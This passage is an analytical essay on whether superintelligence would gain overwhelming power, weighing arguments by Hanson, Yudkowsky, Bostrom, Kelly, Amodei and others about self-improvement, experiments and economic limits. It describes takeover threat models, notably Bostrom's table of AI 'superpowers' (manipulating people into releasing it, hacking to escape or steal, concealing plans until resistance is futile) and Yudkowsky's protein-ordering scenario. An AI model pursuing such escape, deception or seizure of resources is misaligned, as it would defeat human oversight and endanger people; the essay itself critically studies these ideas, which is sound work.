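Here *y* is the AI's level of ability, and the rate of progress depends on that level. The equation rules out very little. If P(*y*) is proportional to *y*, it describes ordinary compound growth, as in a savings account. The percentage growth rate rises only if P(*y*) increases more than proportionally with *y*, and Hanson's examples give reason to doubt that it would. Yudkowsky offered the equation only to show what was wrong with other people's analogies, and said he would bet everything he owned that a real AI would not follow it.

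Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how AI progresses. In *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, Hanson (1998) argued that if half a dozen big insights accounted for most progress, someone could write them on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. He thought this was far from true and concluded that progress must depend on many small insights that take years to accumulate. Yudkowsky replied that the essential idea of general relativity fits into two sentences but takes years to understand. This answers the one-page test, but programmers would still need years to learn the big insights.

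John Clark, another member, thought the size of the insights might not matter. He asked what would happen if progress needed a billion small insights and machines found them at an astronomically higher rate. Hanson said he would first need reasons to expect such a rate. Whether machines could reach it probably depends on where the insights come from, since a fast machine could quickly find those that require only reasoning, but not those that require long experiments. Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed their dispute in 2008.

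More was confident that human-level AI would arrive, but doubted that superintelligence would follow quickly. He argued that humans already have human-level intelligence, yet cognitive scientists had not managed to raise it. He also argued that a community of researchers can match the speed of a faster mind by dividing up a problem, and that faster thinking would not make a major difference without better ideas about intelligence.

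In *Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky (1998) called this objection the best anyone had raised. He answered that an AI with all the human abilities would be well above human level because it would also have a computer's speed. In a longer version of the reply, he imagined a Kasparov who could pause for a fraction of a second while Deep Blue examined a million moves for him. The AI could also rewrite its own program, whereas people do not wire their own brains. This weakens More's comparison, since our failure to improve our brains is little evidence about a mind that can edit itself. But such a mind would also have to understand what it was editing, and today's models consist largely of billions of learned numbers, which nobody can read as a programmer reads code. Yudkowsky himself guessed that an AI would stall at this step, and he admitted that More could be right.

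### What a superintelligence would still need

More also argued that even if a superintelligence appeared suddenly, it would have to conduct experiments and wait for the results, however fast it thought. To change the world much, it would need plenty of money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, and would mostly have to work at their pace. He thought that a few such minds would make little difference to the economy as a whole, and that millions working together would bring swift improvements but no sudden break with the past, which he called "a Surge, not a Singularity". His evidence was that companies had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work.

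Vinge answered More on speed by referring him to the argument that machines could run simulations much faster than people can. But running a simulation does not bring in money or get a customer to sign a contract. Yudkowsky came closer to the point when he wrote that, other things being equal, progress should be proportional to processor speed if either problem-solving is the main bottleneck or the tools for acting on the world are equally fast. More's objection amounts to saying that neither condition holds. Suppose a year's project takes nine months of thinking followed by three months of laboratory work. A mind a thousand times faster would finish the thinking in under seven hours, but the laboratory work would still take three months. Yudkowsky was counting on nanotechnology to provide the fast tools.

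Hanson also raised a problem about growth that applies even if thinking is a large part of production. He argued that a single gain in intelligence or speed makes some kinds of work cheaper once, so it raises the world's output once. If an invention raises output from 100 units to 150 in an economy growing by 3 percent a year, the economy gains about fourteen years' worth of growth at once, but the next year it produces 154.5 units and is still growing at 3 percent. Faster growth requires a steady supply of such gains. An advocate of the singularity can reply that smarter minds would provide that supply, which leads back to Hanson's doubts about whether each improvement makes the next one easier. Vinge's reply to Hanson dealt almost entirely with whether people could understand superhuman minds, so it did not address this objection.

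Gregory Benford, a physicist and science fiction writer, wrote that any singularity disappears once the equation includes a simple "resistive term", and that in reality there is always one. A child's swing with no friction would go higher with every well-timed push, but friction limits its height. By resistance he meant such things as breakdowns, power failures and the hostility of people left behind. A group that raced ahead intellectually would still depend on everyone else for physical power. Vinge agreed that nothing would become infinite, but thought the group would soon have its own infrastructure. Even if it did, building that infrastructure would first take materials, energy and land that other people control, so Benford's objection is strongest in the early stages.

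The Swedish transhumanist Anders Sandberg doubted that a small group could stay far ahead for long. He argued that as knowledge grows, each project comes to need specialists in many fields, and hiring them makes the group larger. He also pointed out that the United States had nuclear weapons first but could not stop other countries from developing them. Vinge replied that new technologies would be so superior and so easy to install that people would adopt them even where they had invested heavily in old ones. This also partly answers More, because faster adoption would shorten the delay caused by old equipment. But it would not shorten the experiments needed to develop the new technology, or force a rival to share what it knows.

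Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, questioned whether superintelligent machines would dominate people. He noted that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president, and suggested that very intelligent beings may lack the inclination or capacity to control every part of others' lives. They might also occupy a niche separate from ours, as bacteria do. The Feynman example concerns inclination, so it does not show that a superintelligence would fail if it tried to take control. Vinge found coexistence plausible and suggested that superintelligences might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where they could exchange data faster. He added that second-rate and third-rate superhumans might still be stuck on Earth with us.

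Nielsen had a stronger argument about capacity. Physicists have good reason to think that no signal can travel faster than light and that no device can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. Computer scientists have also proved that no ordinary computer can efficiently solve Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of working out the output of an enormous circuit from a short description of it. Greater intelligence cannot remove these limits. Vinge had once suggested that any goal would be attainable after the singularity if humans could state it and objectively measure success, but he accepted that Nielsen had found good counterexamples. However, the limits Nielsen listed would not stop a superintelligence from curing diseases or winning a war.

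### Firms and markets as superintelligences

Damien Sullivan argued on the list that superintelligence already existed. No single person fully understands a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel, but companies build them. A chief executive is an ordinary person whose decisions draw on far more information processing than one brain could do. Sullivan credited this to language, writing, money and law, which let people combine their abilities in large groups and regroup when a project ends. He wrote that directly linking minds, as transhumanists dreamed of doing, would change "everything and not very much". It would transform individual lives, but people would combine their thinking in the same way as before. Glen Weyl's view of superintelligence is a later version of the same idea.

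Hanson thought this was the right approach and that it answered Finney's question about how to judge a mind greater than one's own. He wrote that the market does this, and that the smarter creatures are those that can command high wages. But wages also depend on scarcity. If anyone can copy a brilliant mind, competition will push its wage down towards the cost of running it, and Hanson's own forecast about uploads implied a fall in the cost of labour. A superintelligence could therefore earn a low wage and be rated no smarter than a low-paid human worker.

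In *Singularity: Horizon*, Yudkowsky accepted that corporations might count as enhancements of intelligence, but wanted to keep the word "superintelligence" for something far greater. Vinge was more sympathetic, and in an essay attached to his replies he used the corporation as a model for minds after the singularity, because companies change size and what a failed company has learned can survive it. He also told Hanson that his views had become more level-headed over the previous five or ten years. He now thought a superhuman mind might have a decision-maker at the top that was not much deeper than a human, with a vast organisation of lesser processes beneath it, which is close to Sullivan's picture of the chief executive.

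Yudkowsky still had a point, because people in a company exchange ideas through speech and documents at human speed, and adding employees does not always add understanding. A thousand dogs working together could not learn calculus. But people in a company can solve much harder problems together than alone, without any change in their brains. This ability alone does not bring control of the world. Large companies have had it for over a century, and rival companies and governments have usually kept any one of them from taking over. Rivals could check a superintelligence in the same way only if they had comparable abilities or controlled something it needed.

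## The case that intelligence is the source of power

Minds created the money, weapons and laboratories that rivals might withhold from a superintelligence. Yudkowsky based a defence of the strong thesis on this fact, and he, Bostrom and Nate Soares made the argument more precise over the following years.

### Money, guns and charm

In *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky argues that bodies are a poor guide to what a species can do. Five million years ago, predators had claws, and their prey had shells, horns and venom. Our ancestors had soft fingers that couldn't break a tree, let alone rearrange DNA. Their descendants have walked on the moon, though anyone judging the animals of that time by their bodies would have thought our ancestors harmless. Yudkowsky then asks why anyone thinks an AI on the internet could do nothing interesting without a robot body.

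Yudkowsky blames the idea that intelligence means "booksmarts", as in the chess grandmaster who can't get a date. People who think this way treat guns, money and charm as separate things that a clever machine would lack. He replies that people had to invent guns and money, and that money works because people keep believing in it. He argues that people used a single ability, intelligence, to cure smallpox, build aeroplanes and tame fire, so more of it could plausibly do several other things that now look unrelated.

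The argument shows that these things need intelligence to exist, but not that they go to whoever is most intelligent, because the people who control a thing are seldom the people who invented it. *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation*, a LessWrong essay, describes "keyholder" power, such as that of a billionaire who can log into a bank account and move money without needing to be able to invent banking. A new mind that starts with nothing would have to acquire such keys while their owners tried to stop it, whereas the first humans had no opponents who owned banks or guns. Yudkowsky's remark about belief can also be used against the argument, since an AI's money would have value only while people accepted it.

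In the essay, Yudkowsky thought people would distrust anyone who promised a visit to Mars, a grand unified theory, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and cures for obesity, cancer, ageing and stupidity all at once. AI has so far delivered one of these, a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026. It was the only item on the list that needed no experiment, factory or patient.

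### Measuring how small a target a mind can hit

In the autumn of 2008 Yudkowsky tried to define this ability without referring to human beings. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, treats a mind as an optimizer, something that steers the world towards outcomes it prefers. To measure its strength, an observer counts all the possible outcomes (*N*), ranks them by the optimizer's preferences, and counts those at least as good as the one it achieved (*n*). Then:

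optimization power = log₂(*N*/*n*) bits

An outcome in the best 1 in 1,024 scores 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. An outcome in the best one in a million scores about 20 bits, and each further bit halves the fraction.

For example, a four-digit lock has 10,000 settings and only one opens it, so opening it takes about 13.3 bits of optimization power. The figure is the same for a thief who tries every setting, a locksmith who feels how the parts move, and an owner who knows the number. To tell the locksmith from the thief, Yudkowsky proposed in *Optimization* (2008) that intelligence is optimization power divided by the resources used. By this standard, evolution is stupid because it needed billions of years and millions of species to make the butterfly, even though engineers cannot yet make one. Yudkowsky also required a mind to succeed in many domains, so his full definition became "efficient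 cross-domain optimization".

The owner of the lock is a harder case. Hanson commented that it was not yet clear what distinguished optimization power from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. Another reader replied that wealth is a way of outsourcing intelligence, as when someone buys a phone that engineers designed. That is a fair description of the phone, but it means that what people buy is a poor measure of their own intelligence.

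Dividing by resources would require adding money, authority, knowledge and time into one total, which Hanson thought made little sense. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky quotes Hanson's alternative, a production function, a formula that gives a system's output on a task from all its inputs. An economist can then ask how much the output rises when one input increases and the others stay the same. Amodei's marginal return to intelligence is a quantity of this kind.

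Yudkowsky conceded that his division was "handwaving" and gave an example of how it goes wrong. One mind achieves 40 bits using a trillion computer operations, and another achieves 80 bits using two trillion. The ratios are equal, but he thought the second mind was probably much better designed. If each operation tests one blind guess, a trillion operations will achieve about 40 bits, so the first mind may be no better than a guesser. Two trillion will achieve only about 41 bits, far short of the second mind's 80, because each extra bit doubles the number of guesses needed.

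He did not accept that economics had a better answer. He argued that market prices can't measure how smart an economy is, because the economy itself sets the prices. He added that data on the market value of IQ cover only differences among people, and nobody would hire a chimpanzee to run a hedge fund. He was willing to settle for ranking minds by the results they get from the same resources. This definition is sensible, but it does not cover the case the strong thesis is about, in which a smart mind with few resources competes against duller minds with many.

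The number of bits also doesn't always reflect how hard a mind had to think. One reader compared two ways of producing ten million ones and zeros. In the first, no two neighbouring digits may match. Only two sequences qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the digits must form a pleasant song. Many more sequences qualify, so the score is lower, but writing the song is much harder than the first task, which a very short program can do. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only to someone who sees the pattern. Outside games and puzzles, nobody can even list the possible outcomes, and he accepted that the measure was an ideal nobody could calculate exactly.

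A reader of *Optimization* said that he might build a motor vehicle if he had a workshop, a junkyard and the internet, but little more than a litter on a desert island. Yudkowsky replied that this was why he spoke of optimization "processes", and that building a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science. This is a large concession, because the power to build the plant then belongs to a civilisation rather than to any one mind in it.

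### Prediction and steering

Yudkowsky and Soares gave the idea its current form in 2025, when they defined intelligence as prediction and steering. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare an intelligence to an engine, because a rocket engine and a hamster wheel have little in common inside but both turn another form of energy into motion.

Yudkowsky and Soares stress a difference between prediction and steering. Minds that start with the same information tend to agree more as they get better at predicting, because there is only one reality to predict. Getting better at steering doesn't lead minds to share the same goals in this way, and two excellent generals may fight on opposite sides. Training an AI to predict better therefore does not give it better goals. This is partly why they expect people to lose control of superhuman AI by default, a conclusion described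 in AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025).

*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, published in Reason, objects that this definition assumes its conclusion. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict a journey time without driving the car. Yudkowsky and Soares partly answer this by arguing that very good prediction requires some steering. For example, a physicist may notice halfway through an experiment that it needs stronger magnets and change course. But a mind could do this without trying to control anything beyond the laboratory. The stock market, their own example of a good predictor, forecasts share prices better than nearly anyone and has no plan for the world. The criticism matters less for today's AI agents, which steer because companies build them to carry out tasks.

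### Bostrom's three forms and six superpowers

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described three forms a superintelligence could take. Speed superintelligence and quality superintelligence correspond roughly to Vinge's weak and strong superhumanity. Bostrom added collective superintelligence, which consists of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform any existing system across very general domains.

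Bostrom illustrated collective superintelligence with MegaEarth, an imaginary planet with our technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion has the ability of Newton or Einstein, 700,000 such people would live there at once. Large groups do best on work that they can divide into parts and check separately, such as building a spacecraft. For other work, Bostrom thought numbers were a poor substitute for quality, and he doubted that an office building full of hack writers could produce a book as good as Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*.

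Readers questioned how much MegaEarth would discover. In *Superintelligence 5*, part of a LessWrong reading group on the book, Phil Goetz wrote that the world has perhaps a thousand times as many composers as it did in Mozart's day, but not a thousand Mozarts. Using four lists of significant advances, he estimated that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He blamed limited attention, because scientists cannot read most of what others publish. A graphene researcher thought scientists had already made the easy discoveries. The first graphene experiments needed a sheet of graphene and a few wires, while later ones needed several layers stacked without a flaw. AI copies that read everything could overcome the limit on attention, but they would still face the harder experiments.

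Bostrom also argued that each form of superintelligence could eventually build the other two, so their "indirect reach" is equal. He thought present-day humanity has the same indirect reach, provided people can eventually build a superintelligence. The argument therefore can't show that a smarter mind could eventually do more than we could. The smarter mind's advantage is that it would get the same things done sooner, and how much sooner depends on the speed of each step.

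His account of how an AI might gain power has the same structure. *Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading group, lists the six "superpowers" that he thought most useful to an AI that wanted to take control:

| Superpower | What the AI could use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself smarter |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opponents |
| Social manipulation | Winning support and persuading people to release it |
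| Hacking | Stealing computers and money, or escaping |
| Technology research | Developing weapons, surveillance and space transport |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to pay for the rest |

An AI with one of these abilities could use it to gain the others. A superb hacker could steal money and hire researchers to improve its social skills. A commenter in *Superintelligence 8* pointed out that a superb persuader could get human AI researchers to help it, so intelligence amplification need not come first. This is how the strong thesis works in practice, and it is why a list of things an AI lacks is weak evidence of safety.

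Bostrom's definition of a superpower makes the steps look easier than they might be. An ability counts only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI with superpowered economic productivity can already outproduce everyone else put together, so its ability to buy what it lacks is hardly surprising. The difficult case is an AI that is only somewhat better than the best people at one thing. One member of the reading group feared that a trading program might gather trillions of dollars. Another replied that the world would permanently close the stock markets before letting a single trader become so dominant. That defence works only if people notice in time, and in Bostrom's scenario the AI conceals its plans until resistance would be useless.

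### Apes, children and culture

Much of the case for the strong thesis relies on comparing people with chimpanzees. Bostrom notes that human brains are about three and a half times the size of a chimpanzee's but only a fifth the size of a sperm whale's, so wiring must matter as well as size. He argues that if a minor change in size and wiring produced civilisation, the much greater changes possible in machines will probably have more profound effects.

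*Superintelligence 8* quotes a review by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objected that a much larger increase in brain size came before humans appeared and had no such effect. He asked whether a superintelligence might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse. An elephant has a far bigger brain, but it doesn't control the lives of mice. If power jumped only once as brains grew, the next increase may bring another jump or very little change.

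A different objection is that people dominate the planet because of what they have learned from one another over many generations. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes this argument in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who starved in the Australian interior in 1861 while eating nardoo, a fern that is harmful unless prepared properly. The local Yandruwandha people knew how to prepare it, and they kept a third member of the party alive. The explorers had the same kind of brain as the Yandruwandha and lacked only their local knowledge.

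Experiments with apes and children support part of this. In 2007 Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. On problems about space, quantity and cause, the children and the chimpanzees both succeeded about 68 percent of the time. On social problems, such as copying a solution or following a gesture, the children succeeded about 74 percent of the time and the apes about a third of the time. In 2012 Lewis Dean, Kevin Laland and colleagues gave groups of animals and nursery children a puzzle box with three stages, each of which built on the last. Only one of 33 chimpanzees reached the final stage, but many of the children did. The children taught and imitated each other and shared their rewards.

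These results suggest that young children are better than apes mainly at learning from others. Adults may still be better than apes at physical problems, since a two-year-old's brain is still developing. The children may also have had an advantage in the 2007 social tests because the experimenters were human.

Defenders of the strong thesis reply that learning from others is itself a mental ability. Bostrom points out that chimpanzees do not become human-like thinkers even after intensive training by people, while small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers have many highly developed human abilities. Access to a culture is therefore not enough without a brain that can use it. Members of the reading group questioned whether general intelligence was the cause, since the crucial change might have been a better way to store and pass on information. One member listed three rival explanations from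 the scientific literature: the use of symbols, the ability to nest ideas inside one another, and the ability to share goals. All three are features of minds, but none is simply a greater ability to solve problems alone.

This reply keeps the claim that brains made the difference but changes what it implies about AI. If people gained their power by sharing knowledge, AIs could have a great advantage even if none of them were a genius. A human child takes many years to learn what its parents know, whereas, as Bostrom wrote in 2009, each copy of an AI can start with everything its predecessors learned. But the reply also makes the comparison with apes less alarming in one way, because chimpanzees had no accumulated culture of comparable scale with which to resist ours. An AI would face billions of people who have one, and much of its own knowledge would come from the same books and data as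 theirs.

One reader of Yudkowsky's essay argued that people 20,000 years ago were closer in capability to chimpanzees than to us. Another replied that those people had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did. Both have a point, because human brains brought a real advantage early on, but most of what the essay celebrates came much later, with little or no change in the brain.

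### Could one project outrun the world?

In November 2008 Hanson asked what would allow a small group to pull so far ahead. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools, keep the results secret, and emerge with costs so low that it can dominate most industries. He wrote that tools do improve one another, but that such bursts of improvement usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three in human history had been large enough to change the world economy's growth rate substantially.

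Hanson's real-world example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents to a thousand professionals. Hanson asked what odds anyone should have given this team of taking over the world. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, and its tools had not made the team radically productive, even at making tools. Hanson concluded, as he had about AI in 1998, that progress depends on many small insights. In this case, a large community of builders and users accumulates them.

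Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak to count. He said human brains took over and Engelbart did not because of "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work, and the resulting curve of self-improvement. Some arithmetic supports him. A tool that makes one tenth of a programmer's work instantaneous lets the programmer finish only about 11 percent more in the same time. An AI that does the designing itself could speed up the other nine tenths too. Hanson's point about users still applies, though, because a secret project has few of them to show it where its designs fail.

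Hanson and Yudkowsky made different forecasts but largely agreed on what decides how far a winner pulls ahead. Hanson listed factors such as whether early success brings more resources, whether quality depends on a few crucial choices, whether rivals need one another's products, and how easily information leaks. Yudkowsky accepted all of them and added some of his own. Hanson observed that our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form, while farming and industry left a much smaller gap between winners and losers, mainly because people could copy them. He expected AI to resemble farming and industry, while Yudkowsky expected it to resemble the arrival of human brains.

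### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to identify the quantity in dispute, which he called the return on cognitive reinvestment. It is how much further improvement an AI gets by using its improved thinking to improve itself again. He explained it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The reactor's behaviour depended on *k*, the average number of neutrons that resulted from each neutron. In the AI case, if *k* is below 1, each gain is smaller than the last and the total levels off, though with a *k* of 0.9 it still approaches ten times the first gain. The gains grow with each round if *k* is above 1. Yudkowsky used the reactor only as an illustration, and described three possible futures for AI.

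In the "intelligence fizzle", *k* is well below 1 because each further gain needs far more computing power than the last. Suppose the gain equals the base-10 logarithm of the work invested. Then 1,000 units of work yield a gain of 3, and adding those 3 units to the work raises the gain only to about 3.001. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib in 2013, expected something like this because self-reinforcing processes eventually level off. Readers replied that this process might level off far above human intelligence. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on gwern.net, adds that a small advantage in intelligence can bring a large advantage in results, as when a slightly better player wins nearly every game.

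In the "intelligence combustion" scenario, *k* is slightly above 1, roughly as it has been for the world economy. AI speeds up growth, but no single system contributes much compared with everyone else's efforts. Yudkowsky attributed this view to Hanson, who had predicted that the economy's doubling time might fall to between a month and a year. In the "intelligence explosion" scenario, *k* is far above 1 and one AI advances far beyond the rest of the world.

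Yudkowsky drew his evidence for the intelligence explosion from human evolution. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains apparently did not become drastically harder to evolve. People also built on their earlier discoveries, from farming to computers, even though they couldn't enlarge or rewire their brains. An AI might be able to do both. He called his summary of the evolutionary record "incredibly oversimplified". Even if it is right, it concerns how hard it is for natural selection to improve brains, which may be quite different from how hard it is for engineers to improve software.

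Bostrom put the same question into a formula in his 2014 book:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Here optimization power means the skilled effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance means how hard the system is to improve. Suppose the AI does the work itself, so that the effort rises in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the AI improves by the same amount each year, and if it rises faster than that, progress slows.

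Bostrom thought recalcitrance might be low around the human level, for instance if a single missing insight had been holding programmers back. He thought the transition to superintelligence was unlikely to take decades, and he expected it to be explosive if it happened at all. *Superintelligence 6*, from the reading group, breaks his argument into steps. One step is that recalcitrance will not grow much between the point where the AI does most of the work of improving itself and the point where it becomes superintelligent. The writer was not persuaded. Bostrom's reasons show that this step could hold, but he doesn't measure recalcitrance in a machine near the human level.

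Fermi's reactor also shows that growth can be slow even when *k* is above 1. His *k* was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes until he shut the reaction down. Growth was that slow because it depended on the 0.6 percent of neutrons that emerge late, when fission products break down. Without that delay, the same *k* would have doubled the count every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky's explosion assumes gains that an AI can use at once, by rewriting its code or by buying or stealing time on other computers. When those gains run out, in his scenario, the AI is clever enough to design proteins, order them from laboratories that deliver within 72 hours, and build molecular machines with them. Growth would be much slower at the same return if the designs failed and the AI had to keep ordering new ones, or if each round of improvement required a new chip factory.

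## The case that thinking cannot replace experiments and time

Yudkowsky has described an AI that orders proteins by post and builds molecular machines from them. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, attacked an older version of this scenario in *Thinkism*, published on his blog The Technium in late 2008. In that version, a smarter-than-human AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours, works out how artificial proteins fold a few hours later, and has its first nanodevice about two days after that. Kelly supposed that such an AI did appear, on 12 February 2045, and said that "not much" would happen the next day.

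Kelly agreed that people could probably build machines smarter than themselves, perhaps long before 2045, but he thought singularity writers had confused intelligence with work. He quoted a claim in an essay from Yudkowsky's institute that even humans could probably solve the remaining difficulties "given hundreds of years to think about it", and called the belief behind it "thinkism".

Kelly's main examples were cancer and ageing. He argued that nobody can discover how a cell ages by reading every published paper and thinking about them, because the papers do not contain enough of the right data. Researchers have to get it from living things, in experiments that take days, months or years. A cell's metabolism runs at its own pace, however fast the experimenter thinks. Likewise, he argued, physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.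 A simulated cell could run faster than a real one, but researchers would have to check the simulation against real cells running at their normal speed. In 1998, More had remarked that a superintelligence would have to wait for experiments, and Kelly based his whole case on this point.

Kelly is more convincing about time than about data, because he asserts but does not show that the existing literature is insufficient. One step in the scenario he mocked has since partly come true. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of natural proteins far better than decades of physical modelling had. As Kelly's opponents would expect, it used computation to extract more from existing data than people had managed to. But that data included well over 100,000 protein structures that experimenters had taken half a century to work out.

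Kelly also expected AI to ask questions no human would ask and to speed up science, he hoped significantly. His disagreement with the singularity writers is therefore about the size of the speed-up.

### Fewer, faster and better experiments

*Think Twice* (2013), the fullest reply to Kelly, divides his argument into two questions: how much data a mind needs to reach a conclusion, and whether anyone can speed up experiments.

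On data, the essay lists discoveries that people could have made much earlier. The Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed for a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded flight of one was in 1783. Craftsmen were making lenses at least 2,700 years ago, but nobody saw a cell through a microscope until 1665. The balloon is a good example because it needs only cloth, fire and an idea, but the microscope is a weaker one because glassmakers and lens grinders took centuries to become good enough. Both examples also benefit from hindsight. An ancient inventor would have had to pick the balloon from many ideas for flying machines that would fail, and people usually find out which ones fail by building them.

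Another example is a portrait of Napoleon reduced to 6 by 7 pixels, or about 168 bits, which half the people in one study recognised. The essay concludes that a mind with the right mental machinery can learn a great deal from very little data, so a different kind of mind might do in science what we do with faces. But these people had seen Napoleon many times, so they only needed the 168 bits to pick him out from the faces they knew. They could not have used them to work out a stranger's name. An AI that has read all of biology can likewise answer some new questions from a few measurements, if the answers resemble what biologists already know.

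The essay argues that doctors might extend life without completely understanding the cell, by repairing the damage of ageing faster than it builds up, perhaps with knowledge biologists already have. Doctors have often used treatments they didn't fully understand. They used aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. But the less doctors understand about why a treatment works, the more they depend on trials to find out whether it does.

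The essay proposes four ways to speed up experiments: make each one quicker, use less material, run many at once, and choose more useful ones. It describes a robotic system that tests 1,536 compounds at a time, using 23 nanolitres of each. It also suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would learn from a thousand.

Experiments that don't depend on each other can run at the same time, but an experiment that depends on an earlier result usually has to wait for it. If each experiment takes a month, a laboratory with enough equipment can finish a thousand independent experiments in a month, but a chain of three takes three months. The laboratory can sometimes avoid the wait by running every possible follow-up in advance. If each result could lead to any of ten next experiments, finishing all three steps in one month takes 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 experiments.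 A fourth step would bring the total to 1,111. A mind that is good at guessing which experiments will be needed can skip most of these, so intelligence can replace a lot of equipment. But neither intelligence nor equipment removes the wait if the second experiment needs cells that the first one has to grow.

*Think Twice* also points to the Second World War, when six years of effort produced or greatly advanced radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and computers. It estimates that innovation ran three to four times faster than before the war, and attributes this to higher spending, more scientists, harder work and closer collaboration. This is good reason to think research can go faster than usual, but the scientists were no more intelligent than before, so the example shows the effect of more money and more people.

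The most ambitious part of the reply is that simulation could replace slow experiments. Once an AI had checked a model against reality, it could run the model millions of times faster than the real process. Engineers already design bridges largely by calculation. When Kelly republished *Thinkism* on Substack, a reader wrote that experimenting on a digital copy of the world is itself a kind of thinking, but admitted that the copy would not cover everything. *Think Twice* also accepts that somebody will have to verify the models physically. Bridges are easy to simulate because engineers know the relevant laws, but a new drug can fail because of an effect on the liver that nobody thought to put in the model.

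### Amodei's limiting factors

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* takes something from each side. As well as proposing that people measure the marginal return to intelligence, Amodei lists five factors that can keep this return low:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals, machines and people respond at their own pace.
- **The need for data.** Where nobody has made the relevant measurements, cleverness may not help.
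- **Intrinsic complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, so that tiny errors grow quickly.
- **Constraints from humans.** These include laws, habits and the behaviour of governments.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

Returns can diminish steeply in chaotic systems. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the useful forecast by only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Amodei thinks that even very powerful AI would predict such systems only slightly further ahead than people do now.

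He nevertheless expects AI to bring about 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He reasons that more than half of the progress in biology comes from perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He believes that such discoveries could be made at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. As evidence, he notes that the same few people make these discoveries repeatedly, often on small budgets and years later than they could have. Biologists had known of the natural CRISPR system in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene editor.

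The CRISPR example is less clear than he makes it sound. In 1987 biologists had found only unexplained repeats in bacterial DNA. Experiments in 2007 showed that the repeats protect bacteria against viruses, and the gene editor followed five years later. Much of the delay was spent learning what the system did, although cleverer people might have thought of the right experiments sooner. Repeated success also has causes besides talent, since a scientist who has made one great discovery finds it easier to get money and staff for the next.

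Amodei is very sceptical that AI could fit 100 years of progress into one year, but open to the idea of 1,000 years in five to ten. These views are consistent because he thinks that experiments take some minimum time, but that researchers could run a vast number of them side by side. Similarly, a brewery with a thousand vats makes a thousand times as much beer as one with a single vat, but each batch takes just as long to ferment.

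### The arithmetic of a drug programme

Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, three of them spent thinking and seven on trials. If thinking becomes infinitely fast, the programme still takes seven years, so it is only 1.4 times as fast as before. If a smarter designer can also reduce the trials to two years, it is five times as fast. Computer scientists know this rule as Amdahl's law. When thinking speeds up by a factor of *s* and trials take *t* years:

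speed-up = 10 / (3/*s* + *t*)

| Years of trials | Thinking is 10 times faster | Thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.4 times faster overall | 1.4 times faster overall |
| 4 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 5 |
| 1 | 7.7 | 10 |

Almost all the benefit of faster thinking comes from the first tenfold increase. Beyond that, progress depends much more on whether better thinking can shorten the trials than on further speed.

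At the launch of Claude Science, Anthropic's AI workbench for drug researchers, Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan, who sits on Anthropic's board, estimated that AI could cut a 12-year drug programme to seven or eight years (MedCity News, 2026). That would make it 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast. He thinks AI can nearly eliminate delays in finding information and greatly reduce delays in organising work, but he does not expect it to shorten experiments in cells, animals and people. He puts these at about 60 percent of the total time, which is 7.2 years of a 12-year programme.

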